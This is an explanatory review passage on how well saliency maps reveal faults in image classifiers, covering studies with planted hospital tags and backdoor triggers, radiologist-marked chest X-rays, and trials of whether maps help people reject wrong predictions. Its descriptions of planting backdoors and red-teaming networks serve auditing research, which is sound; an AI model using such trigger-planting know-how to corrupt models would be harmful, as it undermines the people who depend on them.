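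A more lenient comparison weighted the ideal map by the map that the same method gave for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with VarGrad the highest. But VarGrad's maps also had a similarity of 0.87 to 0.93 between networks trained on entirely different collections, so its high score means little. The results still suggest that most of the methods responded to the background.

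The other faults were harder to see in the maps. The ratings below are medians on a scale from 1 ("definitely not" ready to be sold) to 5 ("definitely"), for people who saw gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, in that order.

| Network | What the maps showed | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | The animal, according to many participants | 4, 4, 3 |
| Backgrounds that give away the label | The background | 2, 2, 3 |
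| One training label in ten flipped | Much the same with the right and the wrong label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) | 1, 2, 1 |
| Top layers replaced with random weights | No change for Guided Backpropagation and related methods | Rejected because of wrong labels |
| Images unlike the training data | Maps that looked similar but ranked the pixels differently | Rejected because of wrong labels |

The last row shows that judging maps by eye can mislead. For pictures of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was practically zero.

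Most participants who saw maps of the network with the shortcut said the maps did not highlight what they expected, but they rejected this network less firmly than the others, and some recommended selling it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating matched the sound network's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predicted labels. The labels stay correct as long as the shortcut works, so they presumably gave participants little reason to object. Participants may also have wondered whether the network or the method caused the odd maps.

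The participants judged dog breeds, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about. None of the reported conditions showed people the predictions without maps, so we can't tell from the study how much the maps affected their judgments.

### Confirming a suspicion or finding a fault

The experimenters in 2020 knew that the background was the problem when they scored the maps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

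They planted three cues, a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each cue went with one class $c$. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many changed to $c$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{label with cue} = c \,\mid\, \text{label without cue} \neq c\big)$$

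They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score high for the faulty network and low for the sound one, which ignores the tag.

| Method | Hands: faulty | Hands: sound | Knees: faulty | Knees: sound | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: sound |
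|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag to some extent in both kinds of network. For dogs, the gradient maps of the sound network matched the tag slightly better than those of the faulty one. A reviewer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have little idea whether the network relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues single out Guided Backpropagation as especially prone to false alarms because its scores for sound networks are high. But for knees and dogs it also has the widest gap between faulty and sound networks, and a reviewer needs that gap to tell them apart.

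No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it. A blur has no outline for a saliency map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues had also found attribution methods ineffective for cues that are not visible.

The team compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on images without the tag, to imitate a reviewer who happens to have only such images. They argue that this reviewer could not spot the fault if the maps looked alike. The Guided Backpropagation maps did look alike, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other three methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. These low similarities do not show that a reviewer would notice the fault, because the maps of two sound networks might also differ, and none of the paper's measures compares two sound networks.

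The team then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, output from one of two other tools, or only the predictions, and rated how willing they were to recommend the network.

One rival, TCAV, tests a concept that the user defines with example images, such as images with tags, and measures how strongly a class score depends on it. The other ranks the training images by how much they influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings out of 5:

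| Shown to participants | Sound network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty network, and only when warned. The maps were somewhat useful, since people who saw them rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But a rating of 3 out of 5 would probably not stop a hospital from installing the network.

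TCAV also raised no false alarms in the separate computer tests. But somebody has to think of the tag before they can test for it. When the team compared only the ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and sound networks looked alike.

Confirming a suspected fault is therefore a different task from finding an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues advise users who want to confirm a fault to compute maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class associated with it. But users can test for the fault without a map by pasting the cue onto other images, as the team did to decide which networks were faulty. Maps would add the most when nobody has a suspicion yet, but the study found the least evidence that they help in that case.

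### Telling faulty networks from sound ones

Comparing a suspicious network with several sound ones would show how much their maps normally vary. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did this with 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and 24 abnormal ones. Let $z$ be the suspect's map for an image, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the maps of the normal networks, and $d$ a measure of how different two pictures look to people. The anomaly score is

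$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

A score well above 1 means that the suspect network's map differs from the normal networks' maps more than those maps differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary photographs. They counted a method as detecting an abnormal network if that network's average was higher than each of the 12 normal networks' averages.

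Ten of the abnormal networks had obvious anomalies, such as training on very noisy images, and these anomalies usually also lowered accuracy on ordinary tests. The other 14 had subtler anomalies. Six had backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network give a wrong label when a trigger appears in the image. Four were trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner, three were trained without one of the 1,000 classes, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table counts the networks that each method detected. The last method, Caricatures, draws a new picture that excites the same neurons as the original, so it is not an attribution method.

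| Method | Stark (of 10) | Backdoor (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution methods detected only four to six of the 14 subtle anomalies. A 13th normal network would exceed the other 12 by chance about once in 13 times, a false-alarm rate of about 8%. If 5% of networks had faults like these, only about 16% to 23% of alarms would be correct, by the alarm formula given earlier.

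The counts also depend on how one measures the difference between two maps. Guided Backpropagation detected only one of the six backdoors with a second version of the measure and five with a third, instead of four.

A table of accuracy by class would have been a simpler and better way to find some of the faults, because networks trained without a class misclassified every image of it. Backdoors give a stronger reason to look inside the network, because they lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most one percentage point.

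Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images on which a network behaved abnormally. They measured the chance that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All four attribution methods reached at least 0.94 for every backdoor. Integrated Gradients had detected only one of the six backdoored networks on ordinary photographs but did very well on photographs containing the trigger, so the maps were informative only for someone who already had such images.

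Results for the printed numbers ranged from 0.42 to 0.85. Oddly, Integrated Gradients did worst on the network that had seen a number on every training image. Most methods did little better than guessing for the missing classes.

Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so that a failure would be strong evidence against a method. Their normal networks are unusually similar to each other, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training images, far more than an attacker would need. A developer with a single new network would have no set of normal networks to compare it with. However, the tests use a computed distance between pictures, and a person might recognise a meaningful cue that this distance doesn't capture.

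### Triggers and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, made the task easier still by giving the attribution methods images that contained the trigger. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50. Four were triggered by small pictures pasted into a photograph, four by a change of visual style, such as a texture of jellybeans, and four by ordinary objects. A pasted smiley face made the network label a photograph "bullfrog", and a fork made it answer "cicada". The pasted triggers worked on 92% to 98% of new images.

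The test of attribution methods used only the pasted triggers, which covered about 8% of the image. The team computed maps for 100 photographs with 16 methods and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the outline of the trigger. Only occlusion consistently beat the control, an edge detector, on both ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not.

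This result may be less negative than it sounds. Denain and Steinhardt read an earlier version of the study as showing that most methods could roughly locate the trigger but failed to beat a simple baseline. The correlation is also higher for maps that fill the whole patch. If the network recognised the smiley face by its eyes, a faithful map would mark only the eyes and get a low score. Occlusion covers solid blocks, so its maps tend to fit a square trigger. Still, an engineer with only these maps would often have learned little more than from an edge drawing.

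The rival tools, called feature synthesis methods, had a harder task because they start without any images of the trigger. They construct a picture that pushes the network towards a chosen label. Casper and colleagues tested nine of them, including two of their own, with 1,000 online participants. Each person saw pictures from one method, or from all nine together, and chose the trigger from eight options. The best methods clearly beat the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none reached 50%, and none worked when the trigger was a change of style. Showing all nine methods together gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin.

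These figures can't show how much better synthesis is than attribution, because the team scored synthesis by people's choices and attribution by correlation with a mask. Choosing from eight options is also easier than finding a fault without any options. Synthesis can work when the available photographs don't contain the trigger, whereas a saliency map can only mark what is in the image.

One of the new methods, SNAFUE, also revealed weaknesses that nobody had planted. It starts from synthetic pictures that fool the network and searches a large collection for real images that the network processes similarly. For instance, pasting an image of a cat onto a photograph of an envelope could make a classifier call it a carton. The method worked mostly between similar classes. When the team tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles or traffic signs, only one of 1,000 real images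 worked on at least half of the photographs.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

A hospital tag that experimenters paste onto every X-ray of one class is more consistent than most real shortcuts. Networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so Casper and colleagues suspect that they may be much easier to find than natural faults. If so, methods that often miss planted triggers will probably miss natural faults even more often, and success in these tests should not count as evidence that a method will find real faults.

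Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues put each pasted trigger into only one in 3,000 training images, so a reviewer looking through a random sample of photographs would probably never see it. In the earlier wolf experiment, by contrast, every picture of a wolf had snow in it. Casper and colleagues therefore leave open how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool.

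Because of this objection, the detection rates for planted tags and triggers are poor estimates of the rates for natural shortcuts, but the main finding still holds. The studies found that maps highlighted tags in networks that ignored them, and that people hesitated even when the maps looked wrong. Neither problem depends on the fault being artificial, since the highlighted tags appeared in sound networks and the people did not know that anyone had planted a fault.

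A more serious gap is in the methods tested. Only the study of triggers included occlusion, and none of these planted-fault experiments tested RISE. Both masking methods did well in the marketplace study's deletion tests. In the experiments with people, participants saw only gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps. The results are strong evidence against relying on those maps to find unknown shortcuts, but much weaker evidence about masking methods.

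The planted-fault studies also used convolutional networks, mostly designs from 2014 and 2015, and their results may not carry over to newer networks. Domeniconi and colleagues included Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, in their 2026 comparison. On 1,000 ordinary photographs, DeepLIFT had the highest ARCC score of ten methods on the older VGG11 network (0.54) and the lowest on Swin-Tiny (0.07). ARCC is not a test with a known answer, and the researchers put some of the other methods at a disadvantage by computing their maps from an early layer. But a reversal that large is a good reason to repeat the planted-fault tests on the type of network a team intends to use.

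## Comparisons with regions marked by doctors

Ordinary chest X-rays have no planted faults, but radiologists can mark where the disease is, and many researchers compare saliency maps with these markings. The comparison shows whether a map can locate disease, but it's much weaker evidence about what the network relied on.

### From a heat map to a score

Researchers first train a classifier on labels for whole images, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", without telling it where the disease is. They then compute a saliency map for an X-ray that shows the disease, keep the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold, and compare this region with one that a radiologist drew. If $M$ is the set of highlighted pixels and $R$ the radiologist's region, the overlap is the same intersection over union that researchers use for detectors' boxes:

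$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}$$

The pointing test, or pointing game, needs no threshold, because it checks only whether the map's highest pixel lies inside $R$.

Overlap and the pointing test can rank maps differently. Suppose an X-ray consists of 100 squares and the radiologist marks 20 of them. Map A highlights 40 squares, 15 of them inside the marked region, but its highest point lies just outside. Its overlap is $15/(40+20-15) = 0.33$, and it fails the pointing test. Map B highlights four squares, all inside the region, so it passes the pointing test, but its overlap is $4/20 = 0.20$. Overlap also depends on the threshold for highlighting a square. If a stricter threshold leaves 12 of map A's squares highlighted, three of them inside the region, its overlap drops to $3/29$, or about 0.10.

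Coarse maps also can't get high overlap scores on small lesions. Each cell in a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid covers about 0.5% of the image. If a nodule covers 0.1%, a map that highlights only the right cell still gets an overlap of about 0.2.

### Losing to an average mask

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. Doctors had outlined each pneumothorax (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall) in one collection and drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia in the other. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia.

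The team treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel was diseased and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. As a control, they used a map that did not depend on the patient's X-ray, made by averaging all the regions that doctors had marked in the training and validation images. As a more demanding comparison, they trained two networks directly on the doctors' markings, a U-Net, which labels each pixel, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes.

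| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the doctors' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the doctors' markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole segments of an image instead of single pixels, was the only method that beat the average of the markings. That average shows only where a condition usually occurs. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did about as well as the average, and the other four methods did significantly worse.

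Arun and colleagues also scrambled the classifier's weights. A method passed if its maps from the scrambled and original networks were less alike than maps of two different X-rays usually are. Five methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. XRAI failed on both collections. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed the original weight test in 2018 on a network of the same design. Arun and colleagues take XRAI's result to mean that its maps do not depend on what the network learned. Their own localisation scores contradict this, because XRAI's maps matched the doctors' markings significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. Scrambling the weights probably changed the scores inside the maps' segments but kept the segments' outlines, which come from the X-ray.

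On the pneumonia X-rays, SmoothGrad's maps of a random network matched the doctors' boxes better than its maps of the trained network did.

The last two tests compared maps across networks. Arun and colleagues called a method repeatable if two separately trained networks of the same design gave similar maps, and reproducible if networks of different designs did. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored highest among the saliency methods on both tests, with an SSIM of 0.64 for repeatability and 0.49 for reproducibility, while two U-Nets reached 0.98. This comparison puts the saliency methods at a disadvantage because both U-Nets learned to draw the same outlines, while two classifiers that learned only the labels may rely on different parts of the lung, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree. The result still matters in practice because a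 hospital that retrains its classifier may get a different map for the same patient.

None of the eight methods passed every test.

### Radiologists under the same test

Low overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how well doctors agree with each other. In 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta published a comparison in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that measured this agreement. It covered seven saliency methods and ten conditions, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Two radiologists drew the reference regions. Three others marked the same X-rays, and the team scored their markings in the same way as the maps. Harvard Catalyst reported that the maps consistently did worse than the radiologists.

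The gap depended heavily on the condition. In the team's first tests, which used only Grad-CAM, the map's highest point fell inside an enlarged heart 90% of the time, compared with 97% for the radiologists. For lung lesions, the smallest findings, the figures were 22% and about 86%, and the average overlap was 0.03, compared with about 0.42 for the radiologists. The gap widened as findings got smaller. Grad-CAM also did worse on long or irregular shapes, such as a thin rim of air around the lung, but the radiologists did not. When a patient had several patches of the same disease, Grad-CAM often covered them all with one large blob.

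Saporta's team suspected that the coarse grid was responsible, since software has to stretch its 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. This could explain much of the poor overlap on small lesions, but it can't easily explain why Grad-CAM's highest point was so often outside the lesion.

For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the radiologists' overlap with the reference was only 0.12, and Grad-CAM's was 0.15. For an enlarged heart, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher, at 0.28, but the radiologists' was 0.71. A map's overlap score is therefore hard to interpret unless doctors have marked the same images for comparison.

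The team also found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. The rank correlation was weak, at 0.29 across all conditions combined. This pattern makes the maps less useful for catching errors, because they were least accurate on the cases where the network was unsure.

The team released its markings as a public dataset, CheXlocalize. Saliency maps for newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings that radiologists had also marked. Grad-CAM's highest point was in the right region for 58% of them with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The radiologists scored 89%.

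The same study tested the maps on X-rays from the NIH, the American centre that served as the internal test site, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Vietnam. With DenseNet-121, the hit rate was 49% on the NIH images, 54% on the Stanford images and 33% on the Vietnamese images. Moving to a new hospital therefore does not always make the maps worse, but the low figure for Vietnam is a reason to repeat the test locally. The hit rate varied more by condition than by hospital, and for enlarged hearts it was 96% on the NIH images.

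### When radiologists grade the maps

Drawing regions takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers ask a radiologist to look at the finished maps and grade them. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, did this for three-dimensional scans, which consist of many slices. They compared Grad-CAM maps of a 3D ResNet with attention maps from their own transformer. A radiologist with five years of experience, who did not know which network a map came from, judged whether it highlighted a slice that contained the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core. These are the numbers of correct maps out of 50:

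| Scans | ResNet, right slice | ResNet, core of lesion | Transformer, right slice | Transformer, core of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Lung CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |

Across all 150 scans, the ResNet maps showed the right slice in 37 and the core of the lesion in none. The attention maps showed the right slice in 136 scans and the core in 57. They were clearly better at locating the lesion, but they still missed its core in most scans, including almost all the knee scans.

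The result can't show that attention maps explain a network better than Grad-CAM does, because each method was applied to a different network. The ResNet was also the weaker classifier. Given one knee with a torn meniscus and one without, it gave the torn knee the higher score 69% of the time, compared with 85% for the transformer. If it hardly recognised tears, a faithful map would probably not have marked them. In the deletion tests on breast MRI described earlier, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps did better than Attention Rollout, so the method that finds the lesion more often need not be the more faithful one. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one rater and subjective criteria, and could not outline every lesion precisely enough to compute overlaps.

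Grading and overlap can also rank systems differently. In 2026, the New Indian Express reported on a study from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, accepted by the medical imaging conference MICCAI. The researchers tested four vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. They compared the models' heat maps with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap, but two radiologists who looked at the maps preferred MedGemma's. The researchers suggest that radiologists also want to see the area around an abnormality, to judge how far the disease extends, and so may prefer a broader map.

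A Russian news report on the same study, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), adds that the radiologists graded 124 cases. It also reports that when the disease was in a typical place, none of the models located it more accurately than a simple anatomical template. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma followed what was in the particular image only on atypical cases. Atypical cases are a much better test, because a map that just marks where the disease usually occurs will get them wrong.

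The Hyderabad team also found that the maps were less accurate when the models weren't given the diagnosis. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, said that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, a doctor would naturally read the map as the evidence for the diagnosis even though it was partly a result of it.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports worse results for MedGemma. On 637 X-rays, only 3.7% of the model's attention fell inside the box around the disease, compared with 4.2% for a shifted box and about 5% for boxes placed at random. The paper also tested several attribution methods on vision-language models, using the CheXlocalize markings, and none put more than 22% of its scores inside the marked region. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays clearly beat a shuffled control on every measure, so neither the X-rays nor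 the scoring can explain the failure.

Developers sometimes object to overlap scores altogether. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, says they are the wrong measure for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right part of the body without tracing the lesion's exact edge. This is a fair objection to relying on a low overlap score alone, and the pointing test partly addresses it. But it doesn't justify dismissing a map's low score when an average mask or a randomly placed box scores higher, since those don't trace the lesion's edge either.

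### What a poor match can mean

When a map misses the disease, the network may be using the wrong cue, although Arun and colleagues tend to blame the saliency method. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) presents a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Experts graded 116 of its heat maps and found 54% acceptable. They gave 31 maps (27%) the lowest grade, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices instead of the disease.

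Under an overlap score, these 31 maps would count as failures of the method. For a safety audit they could be the most valuable maps in the set, because patients with such devices are often seriously ill, and a network could learn to rate their X-rays as urgent based on the device instead of the lungs. Another sign of a problem with the network was that its urgency ratings on 100 X-rays agreed with a radiologist's only slightly more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, metal is very bright on an X-ray, and a map might highlight it for that reason alone. An engineer could test this by painting over the leads and checking whether the rating changes.

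The network may instead be using legitimate evidence outside the marked region. Radiologists mark only the disease, but to diagnose it they also compare the two lungs and look at the position of the heart. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) tested this on vision-language models by cropping each medical image to a perfectly placed box around the relevant region. Every model then answered fewer yes-or-no and similar questions correctly. The unfamiliar look of cropped images may account for some of the loss, but the result is consistent with the models needing the surroundings. A faithful saliency map of such a model would extend well beyond the radiologist's outline and score lower as a result.

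### What a good match can mean

A good match with the region a doctor marked is reassuring only if a map made without using the network would have missed that region. The heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map that always marks the middle of the chest will pass most pointing tests for an enlarged heart. Grad-CAM's hit rates of 90% and 96% for this condition are therefore weak evidence of what the network used.

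One way to correct for this is to score each map twice, once against the patient's own marked region and once against the region of another patient with the same disease. Only the difference between the two scores depends on the individual image. Suppose that maps for pneumonia overlap by 0.30 on average with the right patient's region and by 0.26 with the other patient's. Most of the 0.30 then reflects where pneumonia usually appears. An enlarged heart is a poor choice for testing maps because the difference would be small even for a perfect map.

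Even an image-specific match does not prove that the marked region affected the output. An edge detector, which ignores the classifier, would also highlight many lesions. With vision-language models, the answer may hardly depend on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, from June 2026, found that the accuracy of a model given only text was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. If a system can reach the right answer from the wording of the question, a heat map centred on the lesion may be unrelated to how it did so.

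A classifier's prediction can also be wrong when its heat map looks plausible. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that such maps can mislead the hospital teams who inspect them before adopting a system. For example, a map could mark a real shadow in the lung that the classifier mislabels, and a reviewer who checks only the location would miss the error.

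Rajpurkar concluded from the 2022 study that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The study supports this for anyone who uses a map to locate disease. We can't tell from it how often the maps were wrong about what the network used, because nobody altered the marked regions to see whether the output changed.

### Training a network to find the disease

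Arun and colleagues recommend that people who want to locate a disease train a network to do so. In their tests, the U-Net's score for pneumothorax was almost twice that of the best saliency method, and RetinaNet had a smaller but significant lead for pneumonia. The drawback is that labelling the training data takes more work. The pneumothorax network learned from 1,931 X-rays in which the disease had been outlined, while a classifier needs only a yes or no for each image.

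Asking a general-purpose model for the location takes less work but has been less accurate. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, models gave the coordinates of nine conditions on the CheXlocalize images. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was right 50% of the time, MedGemma 18%, a convolutional network built for the task 60%, and radiologists 80%. Later models may do better.

A localisation network shows where it finds disease, while a saliency map is meant to show why a classifier gave its label. If a separate classifier reports pneumonia and the localisation network finds none, a radiologist has a reason to look again, even without trusting an explanation of either network.

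Developers can also train one model to give both a diagnosis and a box. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* reports that a model trained this way localised better than every model without such training, and its answers stayed as accurate as before. The paper describes the answer and the evidence as separable, which also means that a model can learn to draw an accurate box around the lesion and still base its diagnosis on something else.

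## Trials of whether maps help people decide

A saliency map can match a radiologist's markings or pass a deletion test without affecting the decisions of the person who looks at it. Researchers therefore test whether maps help people by showing them an AI system's output with and without a map and comparing how well they decide.

### What the trials measure

Some trials measure the accuracy of a person working with the AI, such as a doctor who sees its advice before giving a diagnosis. Others ask people to predict what the network will output for a new image, which shows whether they have learned the rule the network follows. The most important question for safety is whether people reject the AI's wrong advice while still following its correct advice.

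Satisfaction and trust, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, are different outcomes from decision accuracy. A doctor can like the maps, trust the AI more because of them, and still make the same mistakes.

To isolate the effect of a saliency map, a trial must compare AI advice with a map against the same advice without one. Many trials instead compare people working alone with people who get both the advice and a map. If accuracy rises from 70% to 81% in such a trial, the advice alone might account for ten of the eleven points.

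An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the map changes people's accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ on those cases and by $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ on the rest. The overall change is

$$p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

A map that just makes people agree with the AI more often raises accuracy when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong. Suppose it raises accuracy by 3 points in the first case and lowers it by 10 in the second. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the map raises overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but if the AI is right 70% of the time, the map lowers it by 0.9. The map could therefore help in the hospital that ran the trial and do harm in one where the AI is less accurate. A trial that includes only correct advice can't measure the loss from wrong advice, a limitation that *Explainable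 AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges in its own design.

### Guessing ages with good, faulty and random maps

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) describes a randomised trial in which 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's guess, and some saw the guess with a saliency map.

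All the guesses came from the same network, but the maps differed between groups. One group saw that network's own Integrated Gradients maps. Another saw maps from a faulty network trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age. A third saw random blobs that avoided the face.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | How reasonable they found the maps (out of 7) |
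|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| AI's guess | 8.4 | |
| AI's guess and its own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| AI's guess and the faulty network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| AI's guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The AI's guess clearly helped, but none of the maps made a significant difference beyond that. The bad maps didn't significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's answers stayed to the AI's guess. Another group saw no maps, but their AI had a name, Pat, and a picture. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the AI's own maps.

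Participants could ignore the bad maps without becoming less accurate, because the guesses still came from the good network. The trial therefore doesn't show what people would do if a faulty network supplied both the guess and the map. It also can't rule out a moderate effect on trust. Chu and colleagues estimate that the random maps could have moved people's answers up to 1.5 years further from the AI's guess.

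### Deciding whether a label is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants had a task closer to human oversight: they saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct.

Some participants also saw a Grad-CAM map or an Extremal Perturbation map, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw a control map that marked the most noticeable object. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

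The maps did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After adjusting for how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, Nguyen and colleagues found that people with only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with a heat map up to 88.8%. But people with the control map also improved, so some of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object, which a map can do without any information about the classifier.

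The results were worse for dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart. The next table gives unadjusted accuracy on a test set in which a third of the labels were right, a third were wrong on unaltered photographs, and a third were wrong because the researchers had slightly altered the photographs to fool the classifier.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
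| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and control map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation maps significantly lowered people's accuracy on dog photographs. On the altered dog photographs, showing people any map or similar images tended to make them accept the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the maps often marked a broad region of the dog's body without showing which feature identified the breed.

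Rejecting labels raised scores more in this test than it would in real use, because two thirds of the labels were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any of the groups did on dogs. When the researchers adjusted the results to the usual mix of unaltered dog photographs, people shown heat maps still did worse than a rule that accepted every label above a set confidence level. The rule was right 81.1% of the time, and only people shown similar training images beat it, at 82.9%.

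In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, accuracy was also higher with the training images (77%) than with Grad-CAM (68%), but only five of them used Grad-CAM.

### How often people believe wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, in 19 small studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph and an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

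With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Such a small difference makes people poor filters. If the network were right 80% of the time, the predictions that people accepted would be right

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.724}{0.8\times 0.724 + 0.2\times 0.672} \approx 81\%$$

of the time, barely better than accepting everything.

Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. The study can't establish that the maps caused this bias, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden. People might be just as inclined to accept an AI's answer without a map.

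In a harder task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the network's prediction was right. When it was wrong, they succeeded only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the maps gave them almost no help in correcting the network's mistakes.

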